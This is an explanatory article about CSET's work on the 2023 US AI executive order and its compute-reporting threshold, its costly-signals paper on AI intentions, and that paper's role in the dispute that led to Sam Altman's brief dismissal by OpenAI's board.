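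CSET's researchers thought the debate about AI had become too focused on chatbots and biological weapons, and wanted the government to collect information about a wider range of harms. Plans to make cloud companies identify foreign customers were tougher than many of the researchers had expected. They welcomed a pilot project that would use AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems.

CSET later sent formal comments to the agencies carrying out the order. It advised the Office of Management and Budget on draft guidance that covered appointing a chief AI officer in each agency. On 2 February 2024 two of its teams sent NIST recommendations on safety guidelines, AI-generated content and international work. CSET also commented on proposed changes to visas for skilled workers.

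### The 10^26 threshold

The order's most discussed number was its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers had to tell the government about any model whose training used more than that. By a common estimate, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

CSET's researchers knew of no model that had done so by late 2023. They also pointed out that the order defined the models of concern by the danger they posed, but its threshold measured how much computing went into them. The rule could therefore miss a dangerous smaller model or cover a harmless larger one. They suggested that the Commerce Department, which had to refine the definition, also consider how models perform on tests and how widely people use them.

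The criticism was fair, but a threshold based on size has the important advantage that it can be applied before training begins, when a developer knows roughly how much computing it plans to use but can't yet test the model. The order asked companies to report planned training as well as finished models, and a test score could not have triggered the reports on planned training. The threshold works best as a way to decide which models to examine more closely.

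President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before there was much evidence of whether the rule worked. The Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 that developers report quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation. Four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train.

Some of the work done under the order continued in a different form. NIST's AI safety institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with less emphasis on safety. The Trump administration replaced the budget office's guidance in April 2025 but kept the requirement for chief AI officers.

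The threshold also survived in state law. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test helps spare small companies, but revenue is no better a measure of danger than computing is. The European Union's AI Act is closer to what CSET's researchers wanted, because regulators can consider test results and the number of users as well as computing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations.

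### Did CSET influence the order?

The tracker, the analysis and the formal comments all came after Biden had signed the order, so they are not evidence that CSET shaped it, but there is some evidence from earlier in the year. In May 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advises the president, published a report that, according to CSET, cited the center's research heavily and highlighted the center's recommendations on immigration. In June, Murdick asked Congress to make it easier for skilled workers to immigrate, and the order included a section on attracting AI talent to the United States. CSET's research could plausibly have influenced the order in this way, but universities and technology companies had been asking for similar changes for years.

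Murdick also asked for red teaming in his June testimony, and the order included it. This is weaker evidence of CSET's influence, because Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard made the same request at the hearing and was already organising a large red-teaming event with White House support.

The closest match to the order came from another witness that day, Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who by then headed RAND. He proposed that companies report very large training runs, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26th operations". The order set the same threshold four months later. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to draft the order, which makes RAND a likelier source for the number than CSET.

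## The costly signals paper and the OpenAI board crisis

### Making promises expensive to break

Officials can learn a model's size from a reporting rule, but not whether its developer will keep a promise to handle it carefully. In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner addressed this problem in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*. They argued that governments and companies should consider using costly signals, which are statements or actions that would harm the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if it failed to follow through.

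The idea comes from international relations, where governments often have reason to bluff. Honest and dishonest senders can both make a cheap promise, so it tells the audience little. A costly promise is informative if an honest sender gains more from being believed than it pays, while a bluffer would pay more than it gained. Scholars already knew two ways of creating such costs, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs and reducible costs, and CSET's authors applied all four to AI:

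| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models; a vote in an international body |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Licensing requirements for algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, with no way to recover the money | Continuing verification of AI systems; tracking how data centres use AI chips |
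| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret; work on AI standards |

Sunk costs fit the general definition loosely, because the sender has already spent the money and only wastes it by changing course. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. A pledge with a small penalty for breaking it may therefore not persuade anyone.

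Two of the paper's three case studies are about governments. One covers military AI and autonomous weapons, where rivals could misread each other and escalate by accident. The other covers American support for "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights, civil liberties and privacy. By promoting it, Washington publicly commits itself to those values, but it may alienate partners who don't share them and invite charges of hypocrisy. The third case study, on how companies release language models, caused trouble at OpenAI.

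### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the delay of Claude

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a "system card", a long document describing the model's risks and the tests OpenAI had run. "Decoding Intentions" treated the card as a real signal of concern for safety, but one overshadowed by ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. That launch had set off a rush among competitors, some of which hurried their own safety reviews. The paper partly excused OpenAI for not publishing such detailed tests with ChatGPT, saying this was probably because customers were already using the underlying model.

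They contrasted this with Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude. It explained in March 2023 that it had not wanted to speed up AI progress, and that this reason had weakened once ChatGPT was public. Orland (2023) highlighted the contrast in an article on the later dispute.

The paper classed Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost, because the company gave up possible revenue for as long as the delay lasted and could not recover it later. In the paper's view, Anthropic's aim was to encourage restraint across the industry, not to win more customers later.

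This reading has problems. A signal has to be visible to outsiders, but Anthropic explained the delay only as it was ending. Until then, outsiders could hardly tell whether it was holding back a finished product or had nothing ready. It is also unclear how much Anthropic thought it was giving up, since even OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview. A reputation for caution can also attract customers and staff. If it did here, Anthropic recovered part of the cost, and the delay was closer to a reducible cost. Finally, the paper's classification depends on Anthropic's intentions, which costly signals are supposed to spare outsiders from guessing.

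It is also doubtful that the delay slowed competition for long, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway and Anthropic began competing within months. But this counts against the delay as a strategy more than as a signal, because a company can sincerely accept a loss to hold back even if its competitors don't follow. If Anthropic's explanation is true, the paper's narrower point is reasonable, because the delay cost the company more than publishing a statement of good intentions would have.

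### From Altman's email to his return

A director's opinion mattered more at OpenAI than at most companies, because a nonprofit board with a mission to benefit humanity controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. The board had six members in October 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outside directors were Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora.

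The New York Times reported the dispute over the paper that November, and Al-Sibai summarised its account in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. Altman met Toner about the paper and complained in an email that it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic policy research. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Altman then raised the question of removing her from the board.

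Sutskever later supported part of this account under oath. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he recalls discussing Toner's departure with Altman and says he favored it at least at one point.

A more serious allegation is that Altman misled directors to get the votes he needed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises a report by Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker, whose source said Altman had set directors against each other to force Toner out. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that Altman had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate the board. McCauley's testimony in 2026 supported the allegation. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

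Meanwhile, Sutskever was talking to the three outside directors about Altman. At their request, he prepared a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and included screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear".

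On 17 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Sutskever changed sides. At a meeting, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. According to both the Times and Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent.

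The board agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined.

### What Toner, Altman and the law firm said

After stepping down, Toner denied in a statement that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Robison, 2023). In May 2024, she said on The TED AI Show, a podcast, that Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright (Fortune, 2024). She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had lied to other directors after the paper came out to push her off the board, but that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him.

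In March 2024, Altman apologised for his part in the dispute over Toner's seat, though he did not admit lying. He wrote that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the situation with more grace and care.

His apology came as OpenAI announced the findings of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. After dozens of interviews and an examination of more than 30,000 documents, the firm concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its powers and stated its reasons accurately, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". When Toner spoke publicly two months later, Taylor pointed to the review and said he was disappointed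 that she kept returning to the subject.

The review supports Toner's denial that the board was trying to slow OpenAI down. It also weakens the claim that the board had to remove Altman, though a board can reasonably replace a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in which it did not mention the paper or say whether Altman lied.

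The directors' complaints did involve safety procedures. According to an account by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This is compatible with WilmerHale's conclusion if the directors were worried about Altman's honesty regarding safety checks, not about whether GPT-4 itself was dangerous.

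### Evidence from Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure went to trial in spring 2026, and lawyers questioned several people involved in the dismissal. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Toner's video testimony that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". She described Sutskever's decision to confide in her as a starting point. She also repeated under oath that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

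Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His concerns therefore dated back to about November 2022, long before CSET published the paper. Two days after the dismissal, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, opened an email to colleagues by saying that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds" with Altman. Internal Tech Emails published the opening in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026).

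Sutskever's memo is weaker evidence of what Altman had done. Sutskever admitted that he had taken some of its claims from Murati without checking them with the other people involved, and said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. But Murati also testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury did not settle any of this. It rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

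The paper is therefore very unlikely to have been the main cause of the dismissal, though it could have affected the timing. Altman's critics had exactly the four votes out of six that they needed, so they would have been one short if he had replaced Toner with an ally. Toner's claim that the fight over her seat further damaged the board's trust in Altman is plausible and fits most of the testimony. Whether he deliberately misled directors during that fight remains disputed, and nobody can know whether they would have dismissed him in November without it.

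### Should a director publish criticism of her own company?

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, but he disapproved of the paper. He testified that publishing it while on OpenAI's board was "not far from obviously inappropriate", although he no longer remembered what the criticism was. There is a good case for this view. Directors usually raise complaints in private, and readers may assume that a director who criticises her company has inside knowledge. The company's opponents can also use her words against it during a federal investigation.

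The main reply is that Toner wrote the paper as a CSET researcher and that it discussed events that were already public. OpenAI's directors also had a duty to its mission rather than to investors' profits. CSET could hardly have studied how AI companies signal their intentions without mentioning the company behind ChatGPT.

These points justify CSET in publishing the comparison, but they don't show that Toner had to co-write it. She could have left the case study to Imbrie and Daniels, or warned the other directors before it came out. Readers were bound to connect her two roles. But even if she made a mistake, the proper response was to ask the board openly whether she should stay, and her mistake would not excuse misleading other directors about what their colleagues thought.

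OpenAI's lawyer hinted at another conflict of interest when questioning Sutskever. She established that Toner and Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, had both once been associated with Open Philanthropy. These links make the paper's praise of Anthropic look worse, but the questioning produced no evidence that Open Philanthropy or Anthropic had influenced what Toner and her co-authors wrote.

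### CSET and its main funder

Murdick discussed the paper in an interview with Axios on 27 November. He said it was mainly about governments, as are two of its three case studies. He also said he knew nothing about what had happened inside OpenAI. He thought it was too early to say how well companies' signals were working.

He also pointed out that Altman had often reassured governments by telling them that the board could fire him. In the paper's terms, this was a way of tying his hands. The crisis showed that this commitment was weak, because the board fired him and then reversed the decision within days under pressure from employees and investors. Murdick worried that people who wanted to release products quickly for profit now had the advantage.

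Reporters were already examining Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was helping to fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that this network would draw attention away from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and encourage rules that suited the leading AI companies. CSET was open to similar suspicion because Open Philanthropy had supplied most of its money.

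Murdick told Axios that CSET's work was "unbiased" and "nonpartisan", and that its researchers did not start with an ideology. Two years later, in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner called CSET's research "intellectually independent". She said that she came from the AI safety community, but that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that human-level AI would soon transform the world).

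Any research centre would say that it was independent, so CSET's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its own statements. Murdick's Senate testimony had played down both superintelligence and chatbot-assisted pathogens, although CSET's main funder worried about catastrophic risks from AI. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, also argued that CSET's funders had given little attention to the security risks of Chinese AI until Matheny persuaded them. This suggests that influence ran in both directions. But a foundation can shape debate without dictating what researchers conclude, by deciding which centres have the money to hire them.

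### CSET after the crisis

After the dispute, Daniels applied the idea of costly signals to Biden's executive order in a December 2023 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) describes the article.

Toner stayed at CSET and has led it since September 2025. When CSET appointed her, it noted that TIME had named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2024. CSET's page on her lists a Bloomberg TV interview about competition with China and a Fast Company interview about her new job. Her public profile grew after 2023, but media appearances do not show how much of that growth came from the crisis or whether it gave CSET more influence over policy.

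By the time she took over, CSET also had more competition. Toner told ChinaTalk that RAND now had a large programme on technology and security, and that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, was producing more translations and data visualisations. She saw CSET's expertise on China and its data team as its main advantages. She was hiring someone to study frontier AI. In July 2025 CSET had held a workshop on whether AI systems could automate AI research and rapidly speed up progress. Toner thought researchers could now study such possibilities by testing current systems and extrapolating from the results, which suited CSET's methods better than predicting a date for human-level AI.
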